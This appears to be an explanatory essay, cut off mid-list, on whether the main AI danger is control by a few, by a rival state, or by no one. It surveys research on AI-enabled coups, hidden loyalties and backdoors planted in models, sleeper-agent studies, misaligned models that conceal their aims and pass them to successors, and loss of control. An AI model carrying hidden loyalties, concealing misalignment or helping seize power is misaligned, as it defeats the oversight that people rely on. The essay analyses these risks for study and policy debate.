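# Is the main danger of AI control by a few, control by a rival state, or control by no one?

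## Three answers to who would control advanced AI

AI may come to do much of the work that now gives some people power over others, in companies, ministries and armies. People who expect this to be dangerous disagree about who would direct the machines. Some fear control by a small group of very rich owners and political leaders. Others fear control by a rival state, which in most English-language writing means China. Still others fear that nobody would be in control. All of them are concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and they are thinking more about the systems of the next few years than those on sale today.

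### The scenarios

A president who wanted to turn the tax authority against political opponents would need the help of many officials, and some of them would refuse, resign or call a journalist. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, raises this case in a July 2026 essay for the blog Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He worries that a government could instead give the job to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a computer, and that the agents would comply. If AI could also replace police and soldiers, it would make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI where it once needed human supporters.

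The small group does not have to hold political office. If agents can do most paid work, income goes to the people who own the agents and the data centers, and political influence tends to follow money. Barak treats this danger as separate from the authoritarian one. He doubts that a permanent underclass could last in a working democracy, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond, and he worries more about whether the democracy would survive. In practice the two dangers could merge, because a company that owns the best model has no courts or police, while a head of state who has both must get the model from somewhere. The general term for both dangers is power concentration, which means a large shift of economic, political or military power to a few people.

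The rival-state scenario might begin with a Chinese laboratory becoming the first to hand AI research over to AI systems. Each generation of models helps build the next and progress speeds up, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. China's lead grows from a few months until its cyberattacks and weapons can overwhelm any American defense. China would then have a decisive advantage, which is the ability to dominate all rivals, and it might benefit from that advantage without going to war.

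Even if a country won the race, though, a few of its officials or executives would control the AI. For a dissident in Shanghai, a Chinese victory would just be control by a few, and readers in Beijing could find a rival's victory equally alarming. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues point out that even a democracy that won could fall to a "snap coup", for example if an engineer had planted a backdoor in the winning system. The rival-state view is therefore a claim about which few people would rule, and under what constraints. Its adherents want their own government and companies to be strong, while people who fear concentration of power at home want to constrain them.

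### Two meanings of "no one"

"Control by no one" can describe two quite different situations, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from running them together.

One possibility is that AI systems themselves hold the power. Barak summarizes a well-known story of how this could happen from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which each model in a series helps to build and align the next. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The fourth model is badly misaligned, hides this, and makes sure that the fifth is worse. Such stories end in loss of control, meaning that AI systems act in ways people cannot predict, correct or stop.

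The other possibility is that no person or system is in control. A bank might let AI agents decide its loans because its competitors do. A ministry might start drafting rules with agents because the banks' agents file objections faster than civil servants can read them. Generals might delegate targeting because the enemy has. Each of these systems may be perfectly aligned with its user and still contribute to an outcome that nobody involved wants. Through this process, called gradual disempowerment, people may slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them, without any single seizure of power.

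Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In the sudden kind, one highly capable AI takes a direct path to catastrophe. Chin's historical precedent is the 1973 coup in Chile, where the military overthrew an elected government whose party had gained votes only six months before. The gradual kind is unintended and builds up through interactions among many agents. Chin compares it to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when a large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms briefly erased almost $1 trillion from US stock markets.

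Both comparisons are loose. Humans ran the Chilean coup from start to finish, and stock prices rebounded from the Flash Crash within half an hour, whereas people who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt that anyone could reverse it. The Flash Crash does illustrate the gradual handover well, because firms had spent years giving trading over to algorithms before the few minutes in which it mattered. Chin also recommends different remedies for the sudden and gradual kinds. Developers could prevent the sudden kind by halting work as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. The gradual kind is harder to stop at the source because it grows out of abilities that people want, so most of the work falls to whoever manages AI's spread through society.

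The two meanings can overlap. People may gradually give power to systems that turn out to be misaligned. A war that grew out of an AI race would fit the second meaning, even though states fought it, if neither government had chosen it.

### How others have divided the debate

The security technologist Bruce Schneier described this disagreement as early as 2023 in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on his site. His "doomsayers" feared a superintelligent system that nobody could govern. His "warriors" warned of national security threats, such as terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or an arms race lost to China. His "reformers" wanted attention for existing harms, such as racist policing and hiring systems that rate feminine-coded résumés lower.

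Doomsayers and warriors match two of today's answers fairly well. Reformers are a poor match for the third, control by a few, because they complained mostly about discrimination and exploitation, not about a handful of people taking over. Schneier himself raises the fear of concentrated power at the end of the essay. He cites the science-fiction author Ted Chiang, who says that dread of AI is really dread of uncontrolled capitalism, and he calls for tighter limits on corporate power and a publicly directed AI project to compete with the companies. Much of the essay is about motives. Schneier observes that talk of a Chinese threat suits technology investors and defense contractors, though the threat could still be real.

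Amadori and colleagues presented their paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They sort people by what they expect AI to be capable of and by whether they think anyone could control it:

- The dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor to build superintelligent AI, which would surpass the brightest human minds in every domain, will gain a decisive advantage and keep the system obedient.
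- The extinction doctrine accepts the forecast of overwhelming power but expects humanity to lose control of it, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result.
- The replacement doctrine rejects the forecast. AI will take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, while states and markets go on working in recognizable ways.

In this classification, the fear of a few owners is similar to the fear of China, because both assume that AI will obey whoever controls it. The extinction doctrine covers both sudden takeover and gradual handover, so it blurs the two meanings of "no one". The replacement doctrine includes a milder fear of the rich, that ordinary people will lose their leverage if owners no longer need workers. The classification is rough. Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge between doctrines, and they place essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and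 Dario Amodei of Anthropic under replacement, although both men predict dramatic progress within a few years.

Barak's list is the longest of these, with five kinds of bad outcome that can overlap. The first is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is misalignment and loss of control, the third is concentration of power among a few humans, and the fourth is a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian countries. The fifth is what he calls a "hot mess", where things go very badly for no single reason. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI ends badly, it will be in this way, and he compares it to World War I, which no party intended as a four-year global conflict.

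His sketch of a hot mess starts with job losses and a backlash against data centers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and a panicked US government withdraws new models from the public. China begins a secret program of its own, and finally one side, believing it has a temporary lead, is tempted to strike first. Each of the other fears appears here in a milder form. Misuse differs from the other four because a terrorist who does terrible damage does not end up ruling anybody. It still matters to the question of control because it is the main argument against open weights (releasing a model's parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it) and for keeping the best models with a trusted few. Barak warns that a measure against one danger can worsen another.

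### Who leads in late 2026

The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in AI development. On December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the publicly available models and that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Anthropic's main American competitors are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

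Their agents already do a good deal of office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the model's uses, which include filling in online forms, handling customer records, researching on the web, and installing and testing software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long their tasks would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a task length of about a working week for the best recent models, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

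AI is progressing more slowly on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. These results matter for the scenarios because a ruler who hopes to do without generals and senior officials needs machines with judgment, as does a laboratory that wants AI to run its research unaided. However, Newsroom America also mentions a METR study from earlier in November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

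Computing power, or compute, is easier to count. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

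In December 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, probably more than any other developer, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both companies rent nearly all of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The chips come mostly from a single Taiwanese manufacturer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Who controls AI therefore depends on whether one asks about the factory, the data center or the model, but in each case the answer is a small number of firms. These firms compete with one another and answer to governments, so this concentration within an industry is still some way from rule by a few.

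### Four senses of responsibility

The views also differ over who is responsible, and people use "responsible" to mean at least four things. Suppose a bank's AI agent runs on a model rented from a developer, and a fraudster tricks the agent into sending customers' savings abroad.

The fraudster, the bank that deployed the agent and the developer that trained the model all caused the loss, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. On the usual view, people deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The fraudster clearly meets both conditions. A manager who ignored a warning may also meet them, but the developer's engineers perhaps do not. Legal liability is a separate matter, because the law may require the bank to repay its customers even if nobody there did anything wrong. A duty to prevent harm exists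 before any money is lost, and it can fall on a regulator who did nothing to cause the loss.

In all the scenarios, someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A dictator who took power with the help of AI would have caused the harm and would deserve the blame, yet no court in the country could hold him accountable. A government that let a hostile state gain a decisive advantage might have failed in its duty to protect its citizens without causing the attack on them. If a misaligned system does the damage, the cause may be obvious while nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, because nobody foresaw or controlled the system's behavior. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If competition does the damage, blame is hard to assign because thousands of people each contributed a little, which is known as the problem of many hands.

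Amadori and colleagues think developers may come to assume that nobody will go to prison for what a system decides, and that authorities may struggle to fine the organizations involved. Developers and organizations would then have less reason to be careful when they design the next system.

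## The case that the danger is a small group of owners and leaders

Employers need workers, and rulers need soldiers, tax inspectors and clerks. These people can strike, resign or refuse an order, so anyone who wanted a great deal of power has needed many of them to cooperate. People who fear control by a few think AI could end this dependence, for owners as well as rulers. Gaining control through the economy would probably be slow and mostly legal, while a seizure of power could be over in a day.

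### Owners who no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Ordinary people in countries with a lot of oil or minerals often stay poor, which economists call the resource curse. Incentives are part of the explanation. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools and honest courts, because educated people with secure property earn more and pay more tax. A government funded by oil gains little revenue from doing so. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to face the same incentives once AI earns their money for them. The effect could be stronger with AI, since oil runs out and still takes workers to extract.

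They also suggest how to tell whether this is happening. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their corporate customers provided as large a share as oil does in those countries, a government would have less financial reason to care what its people earn.

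Resource-rich states have fared very differently, however. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that the threat of revolt pushed some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Their hopeful example is Norway, which was a well-run democracy before it found oil. Norway's case suggests that rich democracies have a fair chance if their institutions are still sound when the AI money arrives.

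Income will shift to owners on a large scale only if machines replace workers rather than just help them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains that a third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and the worker's wage rises. Economists measure how easily capital can substitute for labor by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. If capital takes a third of all income and capital per worker then doubles, capital's share falls to 20% when σ is 0.5. When σ is 2, it rises to about 41%, and further doublings push it toward 100%.

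Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, accept the usual finding that σ, which measures how easily capital and labor can replace each other, has historically been below 1. They expect full automation to push it above 1, because robots that can do everything workers do can use tools without human help. People's incomes would then depend almost entirely on what they owned.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and the poorer half hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute little to automated production. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, Trammell and Patel think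 the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that small investors can't, inequality could keep growing. Trammell and Patel think a steep, worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop it.

All of this assumes full automation, and some economists doubt that even very capable machines would leave people with nothing to sell. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people became richer, and they spent the difference on other things. He expects AI to make anything a machine can produce cheap in the same way. Spending would then move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer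 pays for, as with a nurse, a teacher or a therapist. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by 21%.

Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and also works for Google DeepMind, says that labor's share of income may well fall, but denies that it will fall to nothing. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend close to none of their income on human performers, because inventors keep giving them new things to buy. That seems a good reply about the very long run. But the sectors Imas has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, who could still go on strike over the next decade or two.

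Comparative advantage is an older reason for optimism. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith grants that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but he uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could still have good jobs. A machine cannot do two jobs at once, so using it for one means giving up what it could earn at another. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $500 in drug design or does ten hours of a human tutor's work. Tutoring by chip then costs $500 in lost drug design, so a human who charges less than $50 an hour is cheaper. But that $50 limit depends on chips staying scarce. If companies build so many that an extra hour on a chip earns only $20, the tutor must charge less than $2. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay.

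Economists as a group expect much less disruption than Drago and Laine do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work. In that scenario, their median forecast was that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. The richest tenth last held 80% in 1939, when the United States nonetheless had elections and strong unions. A tenth of the population is also tens of millions of people, so the forecast doesn't show how much a very small group would hold.

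The economists' timetable may be too slow. Their "moderate" scenario for 2030 includes AI that can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days, and Faisal reported that the best models could already do tasks of roughly that length by late 2026. But the scenario also includes robots that can find their way around a home and do basic tasks, so meeting the coding part early is only weak evidence that the whole timetable is too slow.

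Recent income trends are suggestive, but AI is probably not their main cause. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers' share of income fell to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told her that the productivity gains behind this came mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to make the decline worse because data centers are absorbing money that would otherwise have built houses and factories, and they employ very few people for each dollar invested. He doubts that mass unemployment will follow, but he expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages.

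Owners also gained more than workers from past inventions. A *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic (August 2026) cites a study of patents from the early 2000s. For each dollar of value a new invention added, 70 cents went to profits and 30 cents to workers, mostly those who already had high salaries. The columnist thinks talk of a permanent underclass may be exaggerated and is mostly speculation by people who work in technology, but still expects AI to enrich some people and hurt others in the near term.

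### Whether voters could take the money back

Unequal income becomes a problem of control when the rich can use their money to shape policy. Krugman thinks they can. He also thinks a fall in labor's share of income is worse than it looks, because wealth is so unequal even among the owners of capital. Much of the gain goes to a few extremely wealthy people, who already have a great deal of political influence.

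The usual objection is that the majority can vote to tax the owners. Barak makes this argument in his Windows on Theory essay, adding that neither American party has many principled believers in unrestricted markets and that dislike of AI is one of the few feelings their voters share. The November 2026 midterm elections gave his argument some support. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the publication Transformer, concluded that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favoring safety rules did well, although AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races. However, companies can also buy influence by hiring lobbyists, even after losing an election.

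Voters may also fail to get what would help them. Of the six policies in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists most favored job retraining, with 72% in support, but they gave it a 10% chance of happening. Retraining would also do little in a fully automated economy. The tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend would have to be global, because owners could otherwise move their money to avoid it. Governments have a poor record of agreeing on such taxes.

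For most of the world, the redistribution that reassures Barak would depend on the generosity of foreigners. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that a permanent underclass is unlikely in the United States but that whole countries without frontier AI could become irrelevant. A Filipino call-center worker who loses her job to an American model cannot vote in American elections, and her own government may have nothing to tax. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines and know-how with cheap labor.

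Even in a rich democracy, voters can take the money back only while elections are free and governments obey the results. An AI-enabled coup would end that, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would have less reason to fear their anger.

### Leaders who no longer need soldiers and officials

Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, very few of them in mature democracies. Soldiers in those countries are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so if a general ordered a coup, probably no one would follow. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of how AI could change this. It concerns AI systems far more capable than those that existed in 2025. These future systems would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy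 and hacking.

The fewer people a plotter needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup requires 50 particular people, and that each would cooperate with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If AI replaces 45 of them, only five people have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%.

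Real officers watch one another rather than deciding independently, and coups often succeed because the plotters create the impression that they have already won. In the extreme case where everyone copies the first general, the chance of full cooperation is 90% whether the plot needs 50 people or five, so automation does not help the plotter. Plotters also choose people they trust and can sometimes replace those who refuse. Needing fewer people therefore probably helps a plotter less than the arithmetic implies, but it should still help.

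Copies of an AI model are even less independent than officers. If one model fills all 45 posts, its copies will tend to obey or refuse together. A great deal then depends on whom the model obeys, because a model that reliably obeyed the coup's leaders would remove 45 obstacles at once, while one that reliably refused would stop the coup by itself.

#### Open loyalty to a leader

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict. Nobody has to be planning a coup for this to happen. Having the robots obey the head of state sounds reasonable because he is the formal commander, and a rival power is arming, so there is no time for long tests. The law may also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims to be acting legally, and generals may not want machines that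 settle such questions for themselves. Anyone who later attempted a coup would not need the whole army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when the others could not or did not intervene.

Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over who sets limits on the government's use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one, and The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert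 Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Forethought had hoped that contracts between AI companies and governments would restrain leaders, since a government cannot rewrite such a contract alone. The dispute suggests that a government can make it expensive for a company to insist on the contract's terms. Still, the Pentagon's worry was reasonable. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and an army that relies on a company's model has to consider what the company could make the model do.

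#### Hidden loyalty

Forethought extends that worry to AI systems with hidden loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. It thinks the person most likely to plant such a loyalty is the head of an AI company that has replaced most of its researchers with AI, because few people would be left to notice. If each generation of models helps to build the next, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to later ones, and eventually to military systems. If the models also had hidden aims of their own, the plotters might seize power and then lose it to the models.

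Experiments have shown that models can carry hidden aims, though not loyalty to a would-be dictator. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported in *Sleeper Agents* that standard safety training failed to remove a hidden behavior they had trained into a model. A 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had more encouraging results. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. This fits Forethought's advice that auditors need deep access, which a guilty executive would want to deny them. The model was far weaker than the systems Forethought has in mind, and so were the tools for auditing it.

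A chatbot can defer to its owner even when nobody intended it to. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians. His best guess was that the behavior was unintended, and that the model had inferred who owned xAI and searched for his opinion. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions. This is weak evidence of hidden loyalty, because the searches were visible and people caught them within days.

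#### Exclusive access

Even if no army used autonomous weapons, a few people could gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for themselves. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and it expects fewer people inside each company to have full access as the models become more dangerous and AI takes over the research. A chief executive, or a president citing national security, could still demand unrestricted use. They might use the models to hack military systems or plan political strategy. In the most extreme scenario, a company with an enormous lead builds factories and then a private army before anyone can stop it.

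Companies already restrict access to some AI models for good reasons. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their defenses. This was probably the right decision, but it meant that a private company chose who could protect themselves first.

Competition between companies is the obvious check, and it works fairly well at present because a company that tried to seize power would face several rivals with nearly the same tools. But Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Competition also restrains a president less than it restrains a chief executive, since if one company refuses, the government can look for a more willing supplier.

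The companies divide authority internally in different ways, and Anthropic's arrangements are unusual. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing stock with extra votes to protect its founders from outside shareholders. On October 26 it filed to go public. Fortune's account of the filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, describes a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. The founders can give away their wealth without losing the vote, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their control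 ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

A defender would say that this lets Anthropic put safety ahead of profit when shareholders object. A critic would say that seven people and a handful of trustees will govern one of the most powerful technologies in the world, and that the public can buy shares but will have hardly any influence. Both descriptions are accurate. But the danger of a coup depends less on the votes than on who inside the company can train and use a model without anyone else looking, and we can learn little about that from a share structure.

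Forethought's proposed safeguards would mostly increase the number of people whose agreement a plotter needs. It recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that companies share their most capable systems with auditors and the legislature as well as the executive. Forethought admits that a determined leader could dismantle some of these safeguards on the way to power. But many people would attempt a coup only if an opportunity arose without their seeking it, and safeguards could prevent such opportunities. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who would be able to stage a coup.

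### Character or oversight

Anthropic hopes its models will refuse to help with a seizure of power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to think of itself as one of the many people whose cooperation such a seizure has traditionally required, and to withhold that cooperation even from Anthropic. The argument for this is good. If automation removes the soldiers and clerks who might have refused, a model that refuses could restore that obstacle in every copy at once.

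Barak shares the intention but thinks the method is doomed to fail. He writes in Windows on Theory that he is glad Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs in 2013, but would not want an AI that leaked classified information on its own judgment. He thinks it undemocratic for a company to build such a system. A model also lacks the information it would need to make that judgment. A clerk with doubts about an order can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbor, while a model in a classified facility knows little beyond what its users tell it. Commanders will want machines that follow predictable rules, and Barak expects them to press for versions that refuse less.

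Barak and Anthropic disagree less about leaking than this suggests. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing, at least for now, and a model that only refuses to help leaves people to decide what happens next. But Barak's point about information also applies to refusals. Most steps toward a coup look like ordinary work, and a model that sees one small step at a time may have no reason to object.

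Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. An AI monitor can read more documents than any inspector, so officials could not hide a crime in paperwork. It could also be shown more secrets than a human inspector, because its operators can erase its memory afterward. For this to work, legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens would need strong AI models of their own, and Barak observes that Congress and the courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI. A monitor from the same company as the system it watches might also share that system's hidden loyalty, which is another reason to have several suppliers.

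Oversight seems the better foundation, because people can inspect and correct it without having to trust a company's account of its model's values. But oversight is not enough on its own. Suppose a monitor catches a president breaking the law and a court orders him to stop. Today the order has force because police officers and soldiers would hesitate to defy it. With machines in their place, the order would have force only if someone had decided beforehand that the machines would obey the court over the president.

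## The case that the danger is a rival state

People who think the main danger is a rival state start from the lack of checks on power in China. No Chinese court could order the country's leader to stop a seizure of power, because the courts answer to the Communist Party, and China also lacks other obstacles such as an independent legislature and a free press. People who hold this view expect AI to bring wealth and military strength, and they think whoever leads has a good chance of staying ahead. They argue that an unelected government in that position would use AI to watch its own people and coerce other countries.

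### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known version of this argument is *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thinks a country with superintelligent AI could put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons research, and that they might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.

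Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years at the old pace, the same gap that decided the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be enough during an intelligence explosion. He also expects the leader to be able to disarm a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

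China could get there first. In 2024 its models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but Aschenbrenner expected China to outbuild the United States and steal what it could not develop itself. In ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought power would limit the largest training sites more than chips would. Huawei's AI chips gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of comparable Nvidia chips, which he considered manageable. Security at American laboratories was so poor that spies could take the algorithms, or even the finished model. China's best open-weight model is now about three months behind the American leaders, so he was right not to dismiss China.

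A dictator with the lead in AI could use robots as police and soldiers, and could have AI check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He would not have to fear the coups and uprisings that threatened past dictators. Before today's chatbots, The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* warned that AI could upend the American belief that authoritarian governments eventually fail. Aschenbrenner wants the world to remain able to correct its mistakes, which it could not do under a permanent dictatorship. He does not claim to know that Western values are the right ones, and his argument applies equally to an American president with the same powers.

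He also thinks a lead is the best protection against accidents. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was under control, but a country two months ahead would not risk it. He considers a treaty fanciful, because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this reasoning as a game between two countries, then criticize it, in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Whatever its rival does, each country gets a higher payoff by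 racing, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. It applies here only if AGI is possible soon, if it gives the winner a decisive advantage, if a nation's security depends on who wins, and if the rival is racing or soon will be.

### What the US government says

American politicians of both parties speak of AI as a contest with China. In his farewell address in January 2025, Joe Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China at a Senate hearing that May. A congressional commission had already recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance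 in AI.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. The next day, President Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but worried about losing the American lead, and thought that winning would itself help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins," as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes him. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

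American policy only partly fits Aschenbrenner's argument. The administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected a few months' lead to decide the next century. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to a different idea of victory. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology, and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction.

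### Amodei's ranking

Amodei did expect something like that when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," with 50 million inhabitants who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and then considers who might use it to seize power. He ranks the candidates by how much they worry him:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
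2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centers
4. AI companies

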